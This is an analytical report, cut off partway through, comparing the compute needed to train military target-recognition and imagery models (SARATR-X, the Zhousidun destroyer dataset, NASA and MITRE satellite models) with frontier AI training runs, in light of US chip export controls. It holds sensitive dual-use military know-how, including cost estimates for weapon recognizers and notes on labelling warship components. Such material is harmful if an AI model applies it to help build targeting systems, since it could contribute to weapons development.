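# How much computing military AI needs compared with frontier models

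## How AI computing is counted and how much frontier models use

Military AI is the use of machine learning by armed forces. Machine learning is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An anti-ship missile's seeker may use it to tell a destroyer from a freighter on radar. Drones use it to keep flying toward a target after the radio link drops, and intelligence staffs use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to read and sort intercepted messages. All of these need computing power to train the software and then to run it, and the largest jobs can take millions of times as much as the smallest.

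Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to hold back China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Whether this can work depends largely on how much computing military AI needs. If a few graphics cards are enough to train a missile seeker's software, withholding the best chips may do little to hinder that work, though it could do much to hinder something else the PLA wants. Finding out requires estimating how much computing the military jobs need and comparing it with the largest civilian jobs, which are training and running frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, usually trained with close to the largest amount of computing in use. A narrow model does one task, such as finding ships in radar images.

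### The units

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training even a small modern model takes so many operations that the totals are written as powers of ten, and raising the exponent by one means ten times the chips, electricity or time. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip or data center performs each second. The two differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour, and confusing them is the most common way to get an estimate of AI computing badly wrong.

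A model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text or images that it processes as single units. In English, a token is roughly three quarters of a word.

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on the run that produces the finished model. Development compute also includes experiments, failed runs and later retraining. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it runs, whether to answer a question or to check one frame of video for tanks. A system can need much more of one kind than another. For example, a small detector that watches a thousand cameras day and night may well use more computing in its first year of service than in its training.

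### Three formulas

For a language model, a rule of thumb links size to training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the model's error to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which adds about 4 FLOP.

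Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those that process a given token. One example is a model from Marin, an open research project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives it 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. The run therefore takes 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. Using all 535 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

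Running a finished model needs only the forward pass:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The formula gives 46 billion FLOP per token for the Marin model, so a billion tokens (about 750 million words) would take 4.6×10^19 FLOP. The formula omits the extra computation needed to keep track of a very long document, which can be considerable, so it gives a lower bound for long inputs.

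Both rules suit language models. In many image networks each parameter acts again and again at different places in the picture, so 2 FLOP per parameter is far too low, and one has to start from the FLOP that a single image takes. (Training then costs about three times that figure for every image shown, for the same reason as above.) The third formula avoids the problem, because it looks only at the hardware and works for any model:

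FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. It is never 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

### What one H100 can do

The standard chip for these calculations is the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, a type of chip first made for graphics. An H100's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Its peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8 bits, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The peak is half that, or about 10^15 FLOP/s, with 16 bits, which is more precise and common in training.

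If a training job reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak, one H100 delivers 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5×10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of this size takes about 14.5 million H100-days, equivalent to 145,000 H100s running for 100 days.

The number of chips depends on the assumed utilization and arithmetic precision. The same run needs 193,000 chips at 30% utilization and 116,000 at 50%. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the originally assumed utilization, it needs 72,000. Reasonable estimates of the chips behind a given run can therefore differ by a factor of two or three, which hardly matters when comparing jobs that differ by a factor of 100,000.

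The same conversion gives about 72,000 H100-days for the Marin run, or about 800 H100s running for the roughly 90 days between its announcement on September 2, 2026 and the planned end of pretraining on December 1. For inference, 40% is often too high, because memory and the links between chips tend to limit speed when a model writes one token after another. Epoch AI introduced a separate index of inference performance for this reason in November 2026, listed in its *Our latest work*. The billion tokens in the earlier example would take one H100 about 1.3 days at 40% and more than five days at 10%.

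Because data centers hold many kinds of chip, Epoch measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. It converts each chip by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. This can overstate the power of newer chips that are especially fast at 8-bit arithmetic, because developers may train on them in 16-bit arithmetic, where their advantage over the H100 is smaller.

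### The largest training runs

In mid-2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest publicly known. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold.

The third formula helps to explain how developers sustained this growth. The computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is too slow to explain the trend on its own, but developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to training time. Because growth multiplies, a third of a fivefold increase is the cube root of five, or about 1.7. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.7 gives about 4.3, near the observed trend. Growth from longer runs will run out,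 since nobody wants to wait years for a model that will be outdated by the time it is finished.

If the trend had continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around 5×10^27 FLOP. No run of that size is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since labs keep these figures private and Epoch AI can only count models that someone has revealed. Epoch judged in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the largest models of any period probably become public, but that its database misses many small ones. A secret military model of modest size could easily go unnoticed.

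On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, says these include models that pushed the frontier of capability. So a model can be at the frontier with a fifth or less of the training compute of a model released at least a year earlier. California's and New York's AI laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in deciding which models count as frontier models.

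In a forum discussion that began with backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov's estimate for one of them starts from a guess of 3×10^26 FLOP. Even so, a model at or near the frontier in 2026 seems to use between somewhat under 10^26 FLOP and several times that. 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

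### The largest data centers

The biggest single site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Epoch's estimates for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia imply a similar total. *Huawei Horinger* puts that data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch elsewhere puts it at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies a little under 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

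At 40% utilization, Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents deliver about 3.8×10^25 FLOP a day. The site could repeat Grok 4's training run in 13 days, or do a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since late 2024.

Epoch estimates the capital cost of an earlier record holder, the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power supply, which is a useful figure for converting chip counts into dollars.

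A data center of this size can also do many smaller training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest, could do 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. The site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, which by the third formula would deliver nearly 4×10^26 FLOP in a month, or roughly 2×10^25 FLOP for each run.

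With 40% of 16-bit peak speed assumed throughout, the runs compare like this:

| Job | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s for one week (illustration) | 2×10^21 | less than one |
| Marin, 23 billion active parameters | 2.5×10^24 | 720 |
| A run the size of GPT-4's | about 2×10^25 | 5,800 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 145,000 |

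The first row stands for the "few graphics cards" of the opening question. Grok 4's run is about 250,000 times as large.

### Why the final run understates the need

Looking at the table, one might conclude that a frontier lab needs some tens of thousands of H100s. In fact the leading labs use more than ten times as many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five of them at the end of 2025:

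| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that the data centers it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents using Nvidia's sales and the wattage of its servers. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Two years earlier OpenAI had used about 103,000 H100-equivalents, so its computing grew about 17-fold. The Google and Meta figures are less certain because both companies split their chips between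 AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, outside customers.

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and development and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

If OpenAI had kept its fleet at its December 2025 size for a year and used half of it for research and development at 40% utilization, that half would have delivered roughly 1.1×10^28 FLOP. A training run as large as Grok 4's would use less than a twentieth of that, and a run of 10^26 FLOP less than a hundredth. The fleet has grown since December 2025, so such runs would probably take an even smaller share in 2026.

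Experiments use so much computing because nobody knows in advance which training recipe will work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4 is a cautionary example, because it learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other labs had found.

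Training a frontier model also takes computing after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This second stage has a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 was clearly stronger than o3 after pretraining but scored only 137. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

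Kaplan concluded from this that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even though computing remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Experiments, synthetic data (training material generated by other models) and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. The leader needs the full development compute to discover the recipe, but a follower who already has the recipe needs little more than the compute for the final run. If the recipe leaks, or the leader publishes it, the number of chips needed to reach the frontier falls from millions to tens of thousands. backslashN was pessimistic about schemes that rely on counting chips to control the spread of AI, because smaller clusters than their designers had assumed may be enough to matter.

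An armed force can use even less computing by starting with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run or adapt it. The force then needs computing only for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. A frontier lab's full computing budget is therefore the right comparison only for a military that wants to build the world's best general model by itself. It overstates by several orders of magnitude what a military needs to use a good existing model.

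### What the controls cover

Compute denial means limiting a country's access to AI computing power. At the end of 2026, the United States does this to China in several ways. Export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, make it harder for China to produce its own chips. Epoch AI describes Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, as short of this memory and limited to older manufacturing processes. Limits on remote access apply to renting computing time in data centers outside China.

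How far to restrict chip sales to China is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposes looser rules for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same peak speed. The council estimates that selling China three million H200s in one year would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. That much computing power would also be slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had in use at the end of 2025.

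Some controlled chips and computing time reach China despite the export controls, which is known as leakage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The controls also don't remove chips already in China, and they don't cover weaker chips, which remain on open sale, or open-weight models, which people can download across borders.

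### One system, one armed force, one country

Arguments about whether these measures hurt the PLA often go wrong because people compare different kinds of quantities. For example, the claim that a target detector needs eight GPUs doesn't conflict with the claim that China as a whole is short of a million.

The first of these quantities is the computing that one system needs. Training the model takes data-center chips, while running it takes a chip aboard the missile or drone. The onboard chip has to be small, use little power and be cheap enough to lose, so it is very different from an H100. For onboard chips, what matters is whether a country can get tens of thousands of them.

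The computing needs of a whole armed force are harder to estimate, because the total includes every system, retraining as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics, failed experiments, and the daily running of everything in service. The total can still be modest. In a hypothetical case, a force trains a hundred narrow models four times a year, and each training run takes eight H100s for a week. That comes to 22,400 H100-days a year, or 61 H100s in constant use. If the same force also processed ten billion tokens a day with a language model of Marin's size at 10% utilization, it would need about 53 more H100s, and that number would grow in proportion to the volume of text. If development takes twenty times as much computing as the final training run, the 61 H100s become about 1,220, which is still about a thousandth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

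Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the five leading labs probably used less than half of what was running. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a fixed military need is a quickly shrinking share of it. The computing needed for any given capability is also falling, which reduces that share further.

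When computing is scarce nationally, a government can choose to give its armed forces priority over the companies, universities and ministries that draw on the same stock. The shortage then seriously affects the military only if the military needs a large share of that stock, or if it depends on something the civilian sector would have produced with more computing, such as a better language model. The location of the chips also matters. Small training jobs can run on scattered clusters, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP is far easier with tens of thousands of fast chips connected in one place, and a country with plenty of chips may have few such sites.

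## Target recognition

Target recognition software finds military objects in sensor data and determines what they are. Detection means locating an object, such as a ship at certain coordinates. Classification means determining its type, such as an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. Identification means determining which individual unit it is, such as one particular destroyer among the dozens in its class.

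Each of these needs finer images than the one before. A seven-meter tank is about 23 pixels long in an image with a resolution of 0.3 meters, but only two or three pixels long at a resolution of three meters, which is too few to determine its type with any amount of computing. A 155-meter destroyer is still about 50 pixels long at the coarser resolution.

### How developers make a recognition model

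Much of the published research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. Armed forces value SAR because it works at night and through cloud, but its images look very different from photographs. Metal edges show up as bright points, and a grainy noise called speckle covers the image.

Developers usually start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, often from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million pictures. Many then continue the training on unlabelled radar images. A common method is to hide three quarters of each image and train the network to fill in the gaps, which teaches it what ships and vehicles look like on radar. Developers then fine-tune the network on labelled images, in which an analyst has marked each target and its type.

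Finally, the developers test the model on images they kept out of training. Easy tests can be badly misleading. In MSTAR, an American set of radar images of ten vehicle types that researchers have used since the 1990s, vehicle type correlates with where the vehicle was parked, so a network can score well by recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle. A serious test therefore varies the background, the viewing angle and the equipment on the vehicle, and adds camouflage nets and decoys.

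### What SARATR-X took to train

*SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a foundation model of the same name for recognizing targets in radar images. A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. SARATR-X is a good case for working out computing needs. Five of the paper's six authors work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, and the sixth is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The model has 66 million parameters. Its radar training used 186,600 images from 14 public datasets and ran on eight Nvidia RTX 3090s, which are gaming graphics cards.

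Li and colleagues don't give the running time. Their appendix does give the length of training, which was 600 passes through the images for the final model, and this is enough for an estimate. The network inside SARATR-X is HiViT, and Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *HiViT*, put the work of processing one full image at 15.9 billion operations. They count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. During pretraining the network processes only the visible quarter of each image, about 4 billion of these operations. A smaller network that fills in the hidden parts adds roughly as much again, if it has HiViT's usual size. So:

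- one forward pass: 8 billion multiply-adds, or 16 billion FLOP
- with the backward pass: 3 × 16 billion = 48 billion FLOP per image
- images processed: 186,600 × 600 = 112 million
- total: 48 billion × 112 million ≈ 5×10^18 FLOP

Timing gives a rough check. Zhang and colleagues needed 9.7 minutes to process ImageNet once on eight V100s, Nvidia data-center chips from 2017. At that speed, 112 million images take about 14 hours. If the chips ran at 10% to 20% of their peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s each, the total is between 5×10^18 and 10^19 FLOP.

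One H100 at 40% utilization could do the radar training of SARATR-X in under four hours. Grok 4's training run was about a hundred million times as large. Even if the eight gaming cards had run for ten days at 40% of an assumed 71 trillion FLOP/s each, they would have delivered only 2×10^20 FLOP, and Grok 4 took 2.5 million times as much.

This figure excludes the ImageNet training, which Li's group avoided by downloading trained parameters. If that training made 800 passes through the data, the longest schedule Zhang's group used, it took about 5×10^19 FLOP. It would then account for roughly nine tenths of the computing behind SARATR-X, and its results were free to download.

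### How well it works, and what its successors gained

SARATR-X classified MSTAR's ten vehicle types with 85.2% accuracy when given one labelled image of each type. With five images per type, its accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 90.3% for the best earlier method. However, the test images show the vehicles from nearly the same angle as the training images and against the same grass.

When Li and colleagues tested four types in configurations that differed from the training examples, accuracy with one image fell to 65.0%. It was 65.3% for other versions of the same vehicles. With 25 labelled images per type, accuracy rose to 93.5% and 97.0% respectively. None of these tests involved nets or decoys, so accuracy is probably lower against a crew that is trying to hide.

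Two later projects used somewhat more computing. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) describes one at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which took DINOv2, a general image network published by Meta, and continued its training on radar images. The version with the best results used about 178,000 images and 100 passes. If the project kept DINOv2's usual settings, which process each image in many differently cropped copies, this took around 10^19 FLOP. In the paper's comparison on ten radar recognition tests, with each network adapted in whichever way suited it best, the Air Force model averaged 84.0% and SARATR-X 75.1%.

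The direct successor to SARATR-X, *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), came from the same Chinese military university. Training used 1,200 passes over about 320,000 images on eight A800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American export rules and that the US barred from sale to China a year later. *SARATR-X-v2* reports 10.9 billion multiply-adds per forward pass for the smaller of its two versions. The same arithmetic gives 10.9 billion × 2 × 3 × 320,000 × 1,200, or about 2.5×10^19 FLOP, for that version. That is nearly five times as much as SARATR-X, and would take one H100 less than a day at 40% utilization.

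| Test | SARATR-X | v2, smaller | v2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, five labelled images per type | 95.9% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 50 classes | 85.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| SARDet-100K, detection score out of 100 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 68.7 |

The training data and method also changed, so computing does not explain all of this improvement. Unlike the first training set, the second included images from ATRNet-STAR, a recent Chinese collection of vehicle images. SARATR-X-v2 predicts outlines and contrasts at several scales, whereas simpler methods predict the raw, speckled pixels. This change in method adds about 5% to the computing. In a comparison with the same network and one labelled image per type, it alone raised accuracy on MSTAR from 71.7% to 93.4%.

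Much larger models exist, such as RingMoE, which has 14.7 billion parameters and was trained on 400 million images from nine satellites. A compressed version scored 94.2 on one ship detection benchmark, against 94.0 for SARATR-X-v2, although RingMoE was trained on more than a thousand times as many images. Both scores are near the benchmark's ceiling, which may hide a real difference. Even if all of RingMoE's parameters processed each of 200 patches per image, one pass through its training images would take about 7×10^21 FLOP, roughly 70,000 times less than Grok 4's training run. In *A Complex-valued SAR Foundation Model Based on Physically Inspired Representation Learning*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead trained a model on the phase of the radar echo as well as its strength. Most radar datasets discard the phase.

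### Zhousidun: 608 pictures of destroyers

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a dataset called *Zhousidun* on Roboflow, a public website for sharing training images. The name means "Zeus's shield" and is the Chinese term for Aegis, the American naval air and missile defense system. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset holds 608 pictures of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers and of allied destroyers and frigates. Boxes drawn on the pictures mark the radars on the superstructure and the missile launchers fore and aft.

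Academic work on ships nearly always labels the whole vessel, whereas boxes around the radar and launchers would suit a weapon that has to choose where to hit. The name of the account that posted the dataset suggests a link to ShanghaiTech University, and Gupta and colleagues think someone probably published it by accident. They draw no firm conclusion about its purpose, since its creator could have been a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defense employer.

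The researchers trained a standard open-source detector, YOLOv8-large, on the images. Training would take about 9×10^16 FLOP, or about four minutes on an H100, assuming 300 passes through 608 pictures at roughly 165 billion FLOP per picture, tripled for training. On *Zhousidun*'s own test pictures, the detector scored 0.926 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of components it finds with the share of its detections that are right.

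Gupta and colleagues then built a computer model of a destroyer at sea and took simulated pictures from all around it, as a small drone or a satellite might. The detector's score dropped to 0.45. From nearly overhead, the score was 0.34, and the detector found only 18% of the components, although 92% of its detections were correct. Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field such a detector, but they think that a small number of real images from the right angles, together with modern pretraining, could make it powerful.

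*Zhousidun* consists of images scraped from press photographs and Google Earth, so it mostly shows American warships from the angles typical of news and satellite images. A drone or missile approaching at sea has a different view, and pictures from that view are hard to get. More training time on an H100 would not supply them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites the dataset as an example of weapons-related AI that rules based on training compute fail to catch.

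### From one model to a national program

An estimate for the whole PLA has to cover many sensors, such as satellite radar, airborne radar, infrared seekers and drone cameras, and many kinds of target, including ships, aircraft, armor and air defenses. It also has to count the computing used for retraining and failed experiments.

*SARATR-X* reports more than a dozen radar pretraining runs besides the final one, most of them a third as long. That amounts to perhaps five or ten full runs, not counting unpublished experiments. The multiplier of 20 assumed earlier for a whole armed force therefore looks generous. The run sizes in the low and central cases follow from the models above, but everything else in this table is an assumption that a reader can change.

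| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | 10^19 | 2.5×10^19 | 2.5×10^20 |
| Models (sensors × target groups) | 5 × 4 = 20 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 15 × 20 = 300 |
| Times each is trained per year | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Multiplier for experiments | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Multiplier for synthetic images | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| FLOP per year | 2×10^21 | 4×10^23 | 3.6×10^25 |
| H100s in constant use, at 40% | 0.2 | 31 | 2,800 |

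The central case takes less than a thousandth of the computing used in Grok 4's training run, spread over a year. At $50,000 per H100, the hardware and its data center would cost about $1.6 million. Small image networks often use only a small part of a chip's capacity, as the V100 timing suggests. At 10% utilization, the central case would need 125 H100s and the high case about 11,000, which is still well under 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

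The high case is deliberately excessive. It assumes that the PLA repeats the training on unlabelled images for each of 300 models every month, whereas a foundation model is meant to go through that stage once and then be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning takes little compute, about 10^18 FLOP for 100 passes through 68,000 labelled images with a network of DINOv2's smaller size. A realistic program would share a few foundation models and probably need no more compute than the central figure. Also developing one on the scale of RingMoE, with ten passes through the images and the same multiplier of 20, would add about 110 H100s for a year.

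The computing time needed for synthetic images could change the estimate more easily. Developers make these images by calculating how radar waves would bounce off a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, and the time this takes depends on how exact the physics has to be. The central case allows about 16 seconds of H100 time per image, for 320,000 images per model. At ten minutes per image, simulation alone would occupy some 600 H100s for a year and use far more computing than training. But this is ordinary engineering computation, and an armed force can spread it over many older processors because each image is computed independently.

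The table covers the computing used to train the models but not to run them, whether on a country's daily imagery, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, or aboard drones, as in Ukraine.

### Can computing replace missing data?

A country with computing to spare but too few radar images would get only limited benefit from training longer on the images it has. Li and colleagues found that past a certain number of passes, the network starts to memorize the training set, including its noise, and gets worse on new images. An earlier model of theirs, trained on about 95,000 images, had reached that point by 400 passes.

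Inkawhich tested whether a bigger general-purpose network would help. The test kept each network fixed and gave every new radar image the label of the most similar known one. DINOv3, Meta's later image network, averaged 30.8% over the ten tests with 304 million parameters and 34.4% with 6.7 billion, a gain of less than four points from a 22-fold increase in size. Training on radar images made a much larger difference. A network trained on them reached 60.3% with only 11 million parameters, about 26 points above the larger DINOv3.

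That comparison is somewhat unfair to the general networks, because developers would normally fine-tune them. With fine-tuning, the smaller DINOv2 rose from 29.5% to 71.7%, not far behind SARATR-X at its best. The computing Meta used to train it on photographs made up for a good deal of missing radar data. But fine-tuning on this scale needed labelled radar images of the target vehicles, often thousands of them, and developers are least likely to have such images of an adversary's newest equipment.

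The largest gain came when Inkawhich added 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR to the pretraining, which raised average accuracy with fixed networks from 61.6% to 79.6%. Seven of the ten tests use vehicles from that same collection, so the gain mainly shows the value of having many images of the right targets. However, accuracy also rose by about 13 points on a test that uses images from elsewhere. Inkawhich concludes that data is highly valuable even without labels.

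Computing can most plausibly replace data through simulation. In one of the ten tests, a network trains on synthetic images of ten types of military vehicle and then has to identify the type in real images. An Air Force network whose pretraining had included no images of these vehicles from the test's own collection got 72.4% right, compared with 10% for guessing. SARATR-X got 89.0%, but its pretraining had included real radar images of the same vehicles. An accuracy of 72.4% is far too low for deciding whether to fire, but it could still be useful for telling an analyst where to look.

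Simulating a vehicle also requires detailed knowledge of its shape and materials. This is easy to get for a tank that has stood in museums for decades, but a simulation of a new air defense radar that an adversary keeps hidden can only be as accurate as the intelligence about it. A faster computer would run the simulation sooner but wouldn't correct errors in that intelligence.

Recognition accuracy depends as much on the imaging conditions as on the vehicle. After fine-tuning, the best Air Force model recognized 40 vehicle classes with 99.4% accuracy when the test images resembled the training images. Accuracy fell to 47.6% when the training images had simple backgrounds and the test images had cluttered ones. It was 66.0% when training covered only a 60-degree range of directions around the vehicle and the test covered the rest. Simulation could plausibly fill many of these gaps for a vehicle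 whose shape is known, and this is probably the best use of extra computing for target recognition. To learn the shape of an unfamiliar vehicle, an armed force needs satellites, aircraft and spies. China has radar satellites, and images from one of them, Gaofen-3, make up several of the datasets used to build SARATR-X.

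## Analysing satellite images and drone video

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of information about an adversary. Much of it consists of searching satellite images and drone video for launchers, ships, new trenches and other changes. Armed forces collect far more of this material than people can watch. In Breaking Defense's *'Success begets challenges'*, former deputy defense secretary Bob Work recalls that before 2017, seven-person teams working seven days a week got through about 15% of the video from America's Predator drones. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a 2022 estimate by Maxar, an American satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of its satellite images.

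A recognizer like those described in the last section can do a first pass over all of this imagery. The computing needed then depends mostly on the number of pixels, because training happens a few times a year on a fixed set of images, while the finished model has to process everything the sensors send. The smaller version of SARATR-X-v2, the Chinese military university's radar model, took about 2.5×10^19 FLOP to train. A mid-size detector scanning all the land on Earth once a day would use that much computing in about five hours.

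### Training on satellite images

Many recent models for satellite images are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and process each patch as one token. The rules of thumb for language model compute (6 FLOP per parameter per token in training, 2 in use) therefore also apply to them.

*SatVision-TOA* (Spradlin, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger models, built by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 million small images from MODIS, an instrument on a NASA satellite that covers the whole planet roughly daily. Each pixel is a kilometer wide, so the model can help study clouds and land cover but can't find a tank. Its developers published their total computing time, which many others don't. All the pretraining runs, including those for smaller trial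 versions, took 68,329 GPU-hours.

The GPUs were Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs. The A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If every hour ran at 30% of that speed, the total is:

68,329 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 2×10^22 FLOP

The 30% is a guess, and at 10% the total would be 8×10^21 FLOP. The total at 30% is almost a thousand times the compute SARATR-X-v2 took, but Grok 4's training run used more than 20,000 times as much as that total. A hundred H100s could repeat all of the NASA work in about a week.

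Spradlin and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the model to predict the vertical structure of clouds and compared the results. The score measures how much the predicted clouds overlap with the real ones, and a perfect match is 1. A simple network without pretraining scored 0.219.

| Parameters | Training images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 658 million | 2 million | 0.384 |
| 3 billion | 2 million | 0.370 |
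| 3 billion | 26 million | 0.414 |
| 3 billion | 100 million | 0.464 |

With two million images, making the model more than four times larger didn't help, but adding images did. Every run went through its images 50 times, so the run with 50 times as many images also took 50 times as much computing. The table therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from the extra images, the extra computing or both.

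Models for sharper images improve somewhat with size. Dias, Tsaris and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the exascale supercomputer Frontier (*OReole-FM*, 2024). Going from 87 million to 914 million parameters raised the score from 52.4 to 54.0 on a land-cover mapping test and from 75.5 to 77.4 on an object detection test. Another group's models in their comparison improved from 68.5 to 73.6 on a harder detection test as they grew to 2.4 billion parameters, with most of the gain coming by 605 million. Dias and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data to be worthwhile, and they couldn't get some of their own larger models to train stably for object detection.

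### MITRE's quadrillion pixels

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has run the most direct test of whether data or model size is the limit. For *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million full Maxar images, with over 10^15 pixels in total. Each pixel covers 0.3 to 1.2 meters of ground, fine enough to see vehicles. The images cover 416 million square kilometers outside the United States, counting a place again each time it appears.

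To test the effect of data, the MITRE group trained its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on progressively larger subsets of the images. The model had to fill in hidden parts of each picture. Every run used the same settings and about the same number of training steps, so computing stayed roughly constant while the variety of images changed. Wickrema and colleagues give the subset sizes as 5,000 to 1 million full images in one place and 5,000 to 100,000 in another. To test the effect of model size, they kept the data and training schedule fixed and compared models with 86 million, 303 million, 630 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

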